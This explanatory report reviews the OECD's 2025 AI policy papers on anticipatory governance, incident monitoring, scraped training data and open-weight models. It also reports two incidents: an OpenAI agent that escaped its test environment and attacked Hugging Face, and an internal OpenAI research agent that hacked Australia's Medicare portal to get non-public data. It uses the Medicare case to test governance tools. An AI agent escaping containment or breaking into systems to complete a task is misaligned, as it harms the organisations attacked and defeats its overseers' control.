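# The OECD's AI policy work in 2025: anticipatory governance, scraped training data, open-weight models and company risk reports

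## How the OECD makes AI policy, and its paper on anticipatory governance

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, most of them rich. Its staff collect statistics, publish analysis and draft standards for the members on subjects such as tax, schooling and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The OECD is not a regulator and cannot license a model, fine a company or inspect a laboratory.

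The OECD's founding convention lets members adopt decisions that bind them. For AI, they chose in 2019 to adopt a recommendation instead, which carries political weight but no legal force. A binding decision would have required governments with very different ideas about regulation to commit themselves before most of them had written any AI law.

That recommendation is the OECD AI Principles. Forty-two countries adopted it in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the OECD updated it in May 2024. It contains five values for AI systems, on matters such as human rights, privacy and transparency, and five recommendations to governments. It has no legal force, but legislators can borrow its wording for their laws. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the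 OECD's definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

That is broad enough to include a spam filter. Much of the recent policy debate concerns a narrower category, foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can then adapt to many tasks. The numbers a model learns in training are its model weights. They determine its outputs, so anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

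### From draft to publication

The Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), part of the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, oversees the organisation's work on AI policy. Member governments nominate its delegates, who are mainly the officials responsible for AI in their own countries. Representatives of business, trade unions and civil society also take part. Since July 2024 the OECD has had an integrated partnership with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that previously worked separately. An informal network of over 400 experts does much of the groundwork for these bodies in specialised groups.

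Three members of the OECD's permanent staff wrote *Steering AI's Future*. They presented or circulated drafts to seven committees and working parties, whose delegates sent comments. In the acknowledgements, the staff thank the United States delegation in particular. The Digital Policy Committee approved the text by written procedure, meaning by correspondence, on 13 December 2024. The staff then prepared it for publication, and it came out on 7 February 2025 as number 32 in the OECD's series of AI papers.

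Approval gives such a paper a standing that an academic article lacks. The need for national delegates' consent probably also explains why Perset and colleagues never write that a particular government's policy failed.

### The five elements

Anticipatory governance means preparing rules and institutions for a technology before anyone knows its full effects, and revising them as evidence arrives. Perset and colleagues took their five-element scheme from the OECD's 2024 *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, which covers new technologies in general, and looked for AI examples of each element. How well theframework fits depends on the technology. The risks of quantum computing are still speculative, whereas AI already has principles and regulators, so the OECD suggests that governing AI may be more about filling gaps and co-ordinating.

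Under the guiding values element, governments should decide what they want from a technology and then build those values into its design. The example is the AI Principles and an online catalogue where developers share tools for making AI systems fairer or easier to explain. Perset and colleagues concede that developers struggle to tell which tools work best. Catalogue users can post their experiences, which helps a little.

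Strategic intelligence is information about where a technology is heading. The authors distinguish sentinel monitoring, which scans news and research for weak early signals, from real-time monitoring, which follows events as they happen. They cite the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) as an example of both, and an expert group on AI futures as an example of longer-term work.

Stakeholder engagement has three levels. An organisation can inform people (the OECD runs a blog and a LinkedIn group of over 30,000), consult them (it held public consultations on how to classify AI systems and how to measure national computing capacity) or work with them, as the OECD does in GPAI and AIGO. The paper sensibly adds that governments should consult citizens only where the answers can still change the decision.

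Agile regulation covers rules that regulators can test and revise. Besides regulatory sandboxes, the paper discusses voluntary standards, including the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and due diligence, in which a company looks for harm it might cause or contribute to and acts on what it finds. The paper acknowledges that incompatible standards raise the cost of compliance, and that some standards depend on measures that do not exist yet or that nobody has agreed on, such as measures of explainability.

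The chapter on international co-operation is the least developed. It mostly lists bodies and events: a United Nations advisory group of 39 experts, the 2023 safety summit in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration, and the OECD's own partnership with GPAI. It does not explain how these bodies should divide the work.

### The AI Incidents Monitor

The most concrete part of the paper is AIM, which the OECD launched in November 2023 and has since renamed the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses two definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

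The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the automatic sorting process. The articles come from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 a day and groups those about the same occurrence into one "event". About 1,000 events a day carry AI-related tags. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filters out events whose summaries look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

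The software then repeats the procedure on each article and gives the event the most common label. If an event was first labelled an incident but two of its three articles are labelled hazards, it becomes a hazard. A third model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and fill in details such as country and severity. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any belongs with the new entry.

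The process produces around 10 incidents and hazards a day according to one passage of the methodology and 30 according to another. The OECD does not verify the underlying news reports, and its description of the method gives no error rate for the classification.

The pipeline handles events from one to four days old, and the OECD warns that articles published later are likely to appear as separate events. Something like this seems to have happened in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI tools, from 11 to 13 July. The first entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is dated 25 July. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) followed three days later and appears to describe the same break-in with a second victim added,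 so a count of entries would include it twice.

A bigger weakness is that AIM relies solely on media reports, which Perset and colleagues expect to make its data "incomplete and possibly non-representative". They announced plans to let anyone submit incidents and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. In early December 2026, some 22 months after the paper came out, the OECD still described the submission process as under development and the court rulings as a next step.

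Until those arrive, AIM's trends are trends in news coverage. The OECD's 2026 paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A rising share for cyberattacks could mean that there are more cyberattacks or that editors have become more interested in them.

### The expert group on AI futures

The futures group began work in July 2023. It read the literature, held discussions, invited views from the public and surveyed its own members. The survey started from a list of 131 items, made up of 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). By Perset and colleagues' count, the group ended with 21 potential benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. It then ranked them to find the ten most important of each, which the OECD published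 in November 2024.

Faster scientific progress is first on the list of benefits. The priority risks include more sophisticated malicious cyber activity, races between developers who invest too little in safety, inadequate methods for aligning AI systems with human preferences, and institutions that cannot keep up. This list of risks has aged well. The policy options are much vaguer. For example, a software company and the people suing it could both agree to "Establish clearer rules, including on liability", since it leaves out who should be liable for what.

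The paper's lists don't include probabilities or dates. Foresight, as the paper defines it, is meant to widen the range of futures a government considers rather than predict the right one. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that no later event could count as evidence against the lists, and that a finance ministry with money for three of the 66 options has only a rough ranking to help it choose.

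### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms try out a new product under supervision, typically for about six months. The firms receive waivers from certain legal provisions or compliance steps, along with legal advice tailored to their project. In return, the regulator gets technical and market data, which it uses to judge whether the existing law needs to change.

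The paper's two main examples are sandboxes in Norway and Singapore. Norway's data protection authority launched one in autumn 2020 for AI projects that use personal data, to promote good data protection practice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched one for generative AI in October 2023, to inform global standards and policy. Perset and colleagues present waivers as a defining feature of sandboxes but mention none in either example, so readers can't tell whether the firms were excused from any rule or only received advice.

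They also set out the benefits and challenges for each party, which in condensed form are these:

| | Benefits | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Learning that informs long-term policy; a signal of commitment to innovation; contact with firms; a chance to adjust rules that hold back innovation or create safety risks | Too little technical expertise; products that span several disciplines; deciding which firms qualify |
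| Firms | Faster approval; clarity about what is prohibited; feedback on legal requirements; better access to capital; easier market entry, especially for small firms | Unclear selection criteria; a limited number of places |
| Consumers | New and potentially safer products; more access to AI services | Harm if regulators run the sandbox or its safeguards badly |

That makes eleven benefits and six challenges, and firms benefit the most. The challenges do not include the obvious worry that a regulator who has spent six months helping a company may find it harder to be strict with it afterwards.

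### A test case: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in is a reasonable test of the five elements because anticipatory governance exists for events like this and the dates are unusually well documented.

They come from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used these to build a timeline. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after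 reviewing "billions" of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

The public learned of the breach even later, when the government disclosed it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

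AIM could not have registered anything for most of those 97 days, because it classifies published articles and Event Registry has no event until the first article appears. OpenAI knew by mid-August and Services Australia by mid-September, but AIM could not pick up what they knew until the press reported it. AIM is also more likely to miss some kinds of incident than others. A public chatbot that insults its users gets into the press within hours, while an agent that misbehaves during a company's internal runs gets there only if the company or its victim decides to talk. The open submission process would not have closed this gap by itself, because someone who knew about the incident would still have had to submit it.

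Under the OECD's definitions, the event was arguably either an incident or a hazard. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor.

The other half of strategic intelligence did better. Nineteen months earlier, the futures group had listed cyber activity, poor alignment and incidents in critical systems among its ten priority risks. A government that took the list seriously might have asked which of its portals an autonomous agent could get into, though the group could not have predicted which one an agent would enter, or when.

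Guiding values would have added little. The AI Principles ask for accountability and transparency, but they set no deadline for telling a victim, and nobody can enforce them. Stakeholder engagement, as the paper describes it, consists of blogs, consultations and expert meetings, whereas the Australian government lacked a named person at Services Australia whom OpenAI's security team could call. A sandbox would not have helped either, because firms use sandboxes for products they want to sell, and this was an internal agent on a research task. The advice on due diligence is more relevant, though it is also voluntary. The paper recommends that companies design safeguards at the earliest stages of development, and an agent with tighter limits on what it could reach might never have accessed the portal.

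International co-operation matters here because the company was American and the victim was Australian. A shared format for reports would have let the Australian government warn other governments quickly once it knew.

Australia eventually decided to make breach reporting mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and both acknowledged that the decision to notify was at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. It plans a safety regulator that can penalise companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The bill is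 due in 2027. This is arguably agile regulation, since the government revised its rules when evidence arrived, but it is hard to call it anticipatory.

### What the paper is worth, and what came next

*Steering AI's Future* mainly describes the OECD's own projects. Of the examples above, the Principles, the catalogue, AIM, the futures group and AIGO belong to the OECD, and GPAI is its partner. The paper does not measure whether any of the examples works. It names no policy that a government changed because of AIM and gives no figures on what firms or regulators gained from a sandbox. It cites an evaluation of the Norwegian sandbox, but only as a source for its table and its description of the sandbox.

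The paper's stated purpose was to map existing initiatives onto the five elements, and it did not promise an evaluation. According to its summary, it draws mostly on the OECD's own experience and "much more remains to be done". The mapping is useful to an official who has just taken over AI policy and wants to know what exists.

Perset and colleagues also offer the experience with AI as a source of lessons for quantum technology and biotechnology. This is a problem because nobody can draw a lesson from a sandbox without knowing how it turned out. A ministry could copy the OECD's tools, but the paper's evidence would give it no grounds for preferring one to another.

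Some of the work promised in the paper has since appeared. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), who also wrote the earlier paper, reduced 88 possible criteria for incident reports to 29. Seven are mandatory, meaning that a report is incomplete without them. The framework does not require anyone to file a report, but countries can build it into laws that do. Australia's planned reporting duty would be an obvious place to try this.

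The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance explains to companies that develop or use AI how to apply the AI Principles and the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises. Civil society groups had lobbied for two years for a stronger text. In OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, they complain that the guidance fails to identify many of AI's human and environmental risks, but they call it a useful resource.

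In 2025 the OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, which compare what AI systems can do with human abilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) then set out four scenarios for AI progress. According to the OECD's summary, the scenarios draw on those indicators and on expert opinion, and range from stalled to accelerated development. Readers in 2030 will be able to check them against what happened, which they can't do with the 2024 lists because those have no dates.

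## The paper on intellectual property and scraped training data

The OECD published *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data* on 9 February 2025, two days after *Steering AI's Future*, as number 33 in the same series. It concerns a narrower problem than the earlier paper. Developers of large language models need huge amounts of text, and they get much of it by copying websites without asking the owners.

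The paper draws on discussions at AIGO's meetings in November 2023 and June 2024, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. GPAI's intellectual property project contributed reviews and workshops, and GPAI approved the paper on 30 January 2025.

### What counts as scraping

Data scraping had no accepted definition, so the paper defines it broadly as the automated extraction of data from websites, databases and other sources by software. Norton Rose Fulbright list three features of the practice: software collects the data with little human effort; it works at a scale nobody could manage by hand, often on many sites at once; and the scraper usually has no arrangement with the site's host. Most of the legal trouble comes from the lack of an arrangement, since a developer who gets the same data under a licence has permission.

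EU copyright law uses another term, text and data mining, for any automated technique that analyses digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A post on an open-source forum, *Paper on "data scraping" by OECD*, presents both definitions together. Scraping collects data, while mining analyses it. A company that copies a million pages and resells them is only scraping, and a hospital can mine its own records by running statistics on them. Training a model on web text usually involves both. The difference matters because the EU's exceptions to copyright are for mining, so a scraper who relies on them needs some analysis to justify the copies.

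### Who wants what

The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, a summary of the paper, divides those affected into five groups, including rights holders, such as newspapers and photographers, who want control over their work and often payment for it. Research institutions, another group, want to keep scraping for science. AI data aggregators want to keep collecting scraped data and passing it on, free or for a fee. The best known is Common Crawl, whose archive held over 300 billion web pages in early 2026. AI developers want vast datasets and would prefer to avoid lawsuits.

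Technology platforms both use and supply training data. Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) report in *From scraping to ethical sharing* that LinkedIn trains models on its users' posts, and that Reddit sells its users' posts to Google but has sued Anthropic.

Aggregators often supply data without clear licensing terms or any account of where it came from, according to Sheppard Mullin's *OECD Report On Data Scraping And AI* (2025). A developer who uses this data may not know what the original owners allowed.

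Scraped training data can involve several kinds of intellectual property rights. Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. The EU also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, even if no single entry is original. Trademark law could apply if a model puts a newspaper's name on a story the newspaper never published. Trade secrets become an issue when a scraper collects a leaked confidential document.

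### One article, from website to model

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an investigation into a local hospital. Anyone can read it for free, but the site's terms of service forbid AI training, and its robots.txt file disallows GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler.

Robots.txt is a text file that lists crawlers by name and the pages each may visit. A compliant crawler reads it first and skips the forbidden pages. If a crawler ignores the file, the server sends it the pages anyway, so the file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it. A site can also refuse connections from crawlers, but only from those it can identify.

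GPTBot stays away from the site. But the newspaper forgot to add a separate line for Common Crawl's crawler, which has a different name. Common Crawl has pledged to respect robots.txt, and because the file doesn't block its crawler, it can copy the article into its archive without breaking that pledge. Another organisation then filters the archive to remove duplicates, error messages and abuse, as Google did to make its C4 dataset. The filtered dataset includes the article without the newspaper's terms of service. Any developer, including OpenAI, can now train on the article without its own crawler having visited the site.

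Such restrictions often fail to keep content out of datasets. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset of scraped images and captions. Around 60% of the samples from its top domains came from sites that restrict scraping.

Did anyone in this chain need the newspaper's permission? Copyright is territorial, so the answer depends mostly on where the copying happens.

American judges decide case by case whether a use is "fair", weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original. The EU's 2019 copyright directive instead has two exceptions for text and data mining. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine anything they can lawfully access for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Everyone else may mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved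 the rights by appropriate means, such as machine-readable metadata. Japan exempts uses that do not aim at the "enjoyment" of a work, including data analysis, unless they would unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

For the hospital story, that gives the following:

| Is permission needed when... | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| an aggregator copies the article? | Not if a court finds fair use | Yes, if the opt-out is valid and the research exception does not apply | Generally not |
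| a university trains a research model on it? | Not if a court finds fair use | No, given lawful access | Generally not |
| a company trains a commercial model on it? | Not if a court finds fair use | Yes, if the opt-out is valid | Generally not |

It is hard to say whether the newspaper's opt-out is valid. Its terms of service cover all AI training, but Constantin and colleagues do not count such terms as machine-readable. Its robots.txt file is machine-readable but names only one crawler.

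### The law since February 2025

Two days after the OECD paper was published, a US district court rejected a fair use defence in a case about AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with quotations from judicial opinions, according to Jenner & Block. It trained the system on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, including headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a case. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision in the first US appeals court ruling on AI training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 headnotes original enough for copyright and found that Ross had used them to compete with Westlaw.

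Meanwhile, two Californian judges had sided with developers. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026 (Mills, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, 2026). Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month as the *Bartz* ruling, but both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026).

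The Ross ruling may not settle the question for the newspaper, because the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) argues the rights holders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, and Mills reads the ruling as defeating fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading would help newspapers, which already sell such licences. The newspaper probably has a better claim against a news chatbot that people use instead of reading the paper than against a model that writes software.

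The first generative AI case has reached the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, still analysed the issue and concluded that training involves copying, but he saw no conflict with the normal exploitation of works and no unreasonable harm to their owners. This suggests the mining exception covers commercial training unless the owner opts out.

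He took a stricter view of chatbots that fetch articles while answering a question. This can infringe publishers' rights if the answer lets readers skip the article or if the software scrapes past a paywall, though anyone may still use the facts, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Robots.txt is a weak defence here too. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that chatbots can draw on several scrapers, some of them apparently run by unrelated organisations.

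Legislators have moved more slowly. A bipartisan bill in the US Senate would make developers liable for training without explicit prior consent, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). The British parliament ordered a study of the subject, and the UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March. The European Commission consulted on opt-out protocols from December 2025 to January 2026.

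### The four proposals

The OECD's first proposal is a voluntary code of conduct for scraping, with general rules for everyone and specific ones for aggregators and for users of scraped data. It could include standard terminology, documentation practices and a registry to track who follows it. In the newspaper's case, Common Crawl might record the site's terms alongside the article, and developers would check them before training, so the terms would no longer get lost. But aggregators and developers in every major country would have to join, including Japanese developers, who would be giving up something their law already allows. It is also unclear what would happen to a participant that broke the code.

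Standard technical tools come second: access controls, automated contract monitoring, direct payment systems and common opt-out signals. Part of the problem is that many sites, including the newspaper's, do not configure robots.txt to match their terms of service. With a common signal, the newspaper could refuse all AI crawlers at once.

Constantin and colleagues compared 13 opt-out techniques. They tested whether one opt-out covers all AI bots, applies to individual works, can become a standard and can carry licensing conditions. Robots.txt passes only the test of whether it can become a standard. Really Simple Licensing, a machine-readable licence format, and C2PA, a metadata standard for media files, pass all four. But anyone can strip metadata from a file, and the article enters a training set as plain text, which cannot carry metadata. Websites, aggregators and developers would need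 to agree on one signal, which would still be only a request and would not remove the article from models that have already trained on it.

Standard contract terms would give the newspaper a ready-made licence to offer, which either side could adapt. This would mainly help small publishers, which often lack the legal staff to negotiate. Over 30 licensing deals existed by the end of 2024, but mostly with large publishers such as Condé Nast and the *Financial Times*. Developers would still be free to refuse a licence, and the two sides would still have to agree on a price. In Japan, a developer can generally use the newspaper's articles without paying, though it might still want a licence to get the archive or a steady supply of new stories.

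The last proposal, raising awareness, is the cheapest and the weakest. The newspaper might learn about the missing line in its robots.txt file, and chatbot users might learn to avoid prompts that get round safeguards. Trade bodies and AI companies would have to inform them. But the newspaper couldn't find out whether its article was in a training set. Abreu Advogados' *OECD Report on Artificial Intelligence, Data Scraping and the Challenges* (2025) notes that the paper treats this lack of transparency as one of the main obstacles to enforcing rights.

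### Voluntary measures and the question of payment

The best argument for the voluntary approach is that copyright rules differ between countries. As the table above shows, a developer can face three different rules for one article, and CEIMIA's *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy* (2025), a comparison of national copyright rules, describes a growing divergence. A code or a file format can be used in several countries without any parliament changing its law, and its authors can revise it quickly. For many creators, the alternative is a lawsuit they cannot afford. The OECD also leaves room for governments to update their laws later.

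One objection to voluntary measures is that they bind nobody. Sheppard Mullin's lawyers warn that such commitments work only if everyone adopts them, and that bad actors are unlikely to comply. A scrupulous developer that leaves out opted-out news may also end up with a worse model than a rival that keeps it in.

The bigger gap is that none of the four proposals settles whether a developer owes a regional newspaper money. They are reasonable answers to co-ordination problems, where everyone gains from a shared vocabulary or format, but over payment the two sides' interests conflict. Boiko (2026) similarly complains that ways of compensating creators and investors under EU database law have not kept pace with AI.

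Even a government that wanted royalties would struggle to calculate them. One method estimates each work's contribution by retraining the model without that work and comparing the results, which means a separate retraining for every work. Constantin and colleagues judge this infeasible for large models.

### The follow-up

In October 2025 the OECD returned to the subject with *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*, which divides the sources of training data into two groups. Developers can collect data directly from people and organisations, either by recording what they provide and do or by accepting voluntary donations. They can also get it from third parties, through commercial licences or "non-commercial practices", a category that includes both open data and scraping. The label is odd for scraping, since many scrapers are companies, but it presumably means that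 nobody pays for the data. The taxonomy does not rank the methods, because it is a basis for later analysis of privacy and data governance.

*From scraping to ethical sharing*, a report by Constantin and colleagues, appeared in December 2025, and the OECD presented it on its website in March 2026. It is the first product of VIADUCT, a GPAI-associated project run by the French research institute Inria, but OECD and GPAI members did not approve it. The report draws on 25 interviews, two workshops and a literature review, and mainly covers EU law. The interviewees include two of the report's authors, Google, Common Crawl and a French press association, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

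The paper divides data into five legal regimes that can overlap: copyrighted content, personal data, trade secrets, public sector data and open data. A copyrighted story about a hospital, for example, also contains personal data if it names patients, so a copyright licence alone would not make it safe to use. The paper finds no single solution and proposes experiments in particular sectors, which had not yet been chosen.

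As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have adopted the OECD's scraping code. The closest thing from its network is GPAI's *Guidelines for Scraping or Collecting Publicly Accessible Data* (2025), which offers general recommendations that do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or GPAI. The EU has gone further with the copyright chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it promise to avoid listed piracy sites and not to bypass technical barriers to scraping, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, a binding law with no equivalent behind the OECD's proposal.

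## The primer on AI openness

*AI openness: A primer for policymakers*, which the OECD published on 14 August 2025 as number 44 in the same series as the scraping paper, deals with what developers release once they have trained a model. AIGO discussed an outline in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024, and GPAI approved the text on 25 June 2025. The staff must have kept editing after the approval, because the primer mentions GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models that OpenAI released that August. Other parts are older. The examples of models that developers share only through controlled access are GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023.

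### Why "open-source AI" is misleading

Anyone who has the source code of an ordinary program can read it, change it and rebuild the program. A foundation model has no single component equivalent to source code. The developer writes training code and runs it on data to produce the weights. Separate inference code then uses the weights to answer questions. The developer can publish or withhold each of these components, and the documentation, separately.

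The weights matter most for policy because someone who has them and knows the architecture can write the inference code or ask a chatbot to write it. But someone who has only the training code still needs the data and computing power to train the model, which few organisations can afford.

Developers often call a model open source because people can download its weights, even if the licence forbids some uses. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, criticised Meta for describing its Llama models this way. Software licences may also not suit weights, which are data rather than instructions. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) calls this an untested legal grey area.

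The OECD compares two attempts at a better definition. OSI's definition requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that they have it in the form best suited to modification. The definition from the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, requires developers to release the architecture, the weights and information about the training data under licences that let anyone reuse them without restriction.

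The OECD's comparison calls OSI's definition a draft, but OSI had announced it on 28 October 2024, as Brockmeier reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024). The comparison also implies that only the Linux Foundation requires information about a model's components. OSI asks for a description of the data too, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases supplied it. According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), that may help to explain why the definition did not gain support, and it is probably better to measure openness component by component.

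### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation's framework does this. It lists 17 components of a complete release, two of them optional (sample outputs and metadata), and sorts the other 15 into three classes. Each class includes everything in the one above it in this table:

| Class | What the developer must add |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
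| II, Open Tooling | Training code, inference code, evaluation code, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, datasets, data preprocessing code, intermediate checkpoints |

A model card describes a model's intended uses and risks, a data card summarises its training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Components count only if they carry an open licence, except datasets, which may carry any licence. BLOOM, a model built by an open research collaboration, does not qualify for any class because its licence restricts how people may use it.

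The OECD misdescribes Class II, the middle class in White and colleagues' classification, when it says the class includes "key datasets". The only data Class II requires is the evaluation data, meaning the questions used to test the model. An official who relied on the primer might expect a Class II release to show what the model was trained on, but only a Class I release does that.

OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good test case for the framework. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models, gave the OLMo family the top score on its openness index because the weights, training data and code are permissively licensed. That covers most of Class II and the hardest part of Class I, the datasets. OLMo 3 would reach Class I if the institute has also published the intermediate checkpoints and the remaining documentation. GPT-OSS has an equally permissive licence,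 but OpenAI disclosed little beyond the weights, so it probably fails even Class III, which requires a data card. Both are open-weight models in the OECD's sense, so a buyer can't tell from that label how much else the developer has released.

### What the market data count

The primer's main original evidence comes from AIKoD (AI Knowledge on Demand), an experimental OECD database. Staff scrape the public price lists of cloud providers (companies that host models and sell access to them) and use archived web pages to fill in earlier months. In May 2025 the database covered 51 providers in 11 countries, selling models from developers in 14 countries. Open-weight models made up about 55% of the models on offer in April 2025.

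The database assigns countries by company headquarters. The United States led in developing open-weight models, followed by China and France, while the Netherlands and Singapore scored highly as hosts despite having few developers of their own.

The 55% is a share of products on a price list, so a model that nobody uses counts as much as one with millions of users. *AIKoD data*, the OECD's methodological note, lists the number of parameters as one of six characteristics that distinguish one model from another, so a developer that offers the same model in five sizes can add five entries. The database also leaves out models that organisations run only on their own machines, though the ability to do so is one of the main reasons to want open weights.

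Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter's customers compare models before choosing one, so they are not typical.

The OECD also warns that access restrictions may lead AIKoD to undercount providers in China. This gap is more serious because seven of those eight models were Chinese. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief from June 2026, has newer figures. It reports that the number of language models on the market rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026, but not how many had open weights.

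The primer shows that the average quality of open-weight models rose quickly from early 2024, but it doesn't show how far they trailed closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that gap in days. He compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap could be longer, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

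The lag also depends on the skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber capabilities.

### Benefits and risks

The OECD lists eleven benefits and six risks of releasing model weights, in no particular order and without weighing them. The same feature of a release often produces both a benefit and a risk, so they are easier to follow in pairs.

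Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can test the model as often as they like and alter its internals to study why it behaves as it does. They usually can't do this through an API, the interface through which companies sell access to closed models. But an API lets the company see what its customers are doing. The company can also inspect the examples a customer wants to use to fine-tune the model, or train it further, which it can't do when people run the model on their own computers.

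Running a model locally also keeps data private. A hospital can use an open-weight model on patient records without sending them to a vendor, and the model will work without an internet connection. But the developer can't take the model back. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and some will prefer the old one.

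Fine-tuning lets people adapt a model to a neglected language or a specialised trade, but it also lets them weaken or remove the model's safeguards. The best-documented harm in the primer is of this general kind. The OECD cites 2023 research indicating that the release of image-generating models led to a significant rise in sexual abuse images of children and in intimate images made without consent. Companies that run such models as a service can filter requests and outputs, but filters on a downloaded model are hard to enforce.

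In cybersecurity, defenders can use open weights to rehearse attacks with the tools their adversaries have. Attackers can use them too, and some researchers think attackers gain more than defenders, since exploiting a weakness is often quicker than fixing it. A release can also affect other companies' products. Researchers have used open weights to develop ways of getting round safeguards, and these methods then worked on closed models too.

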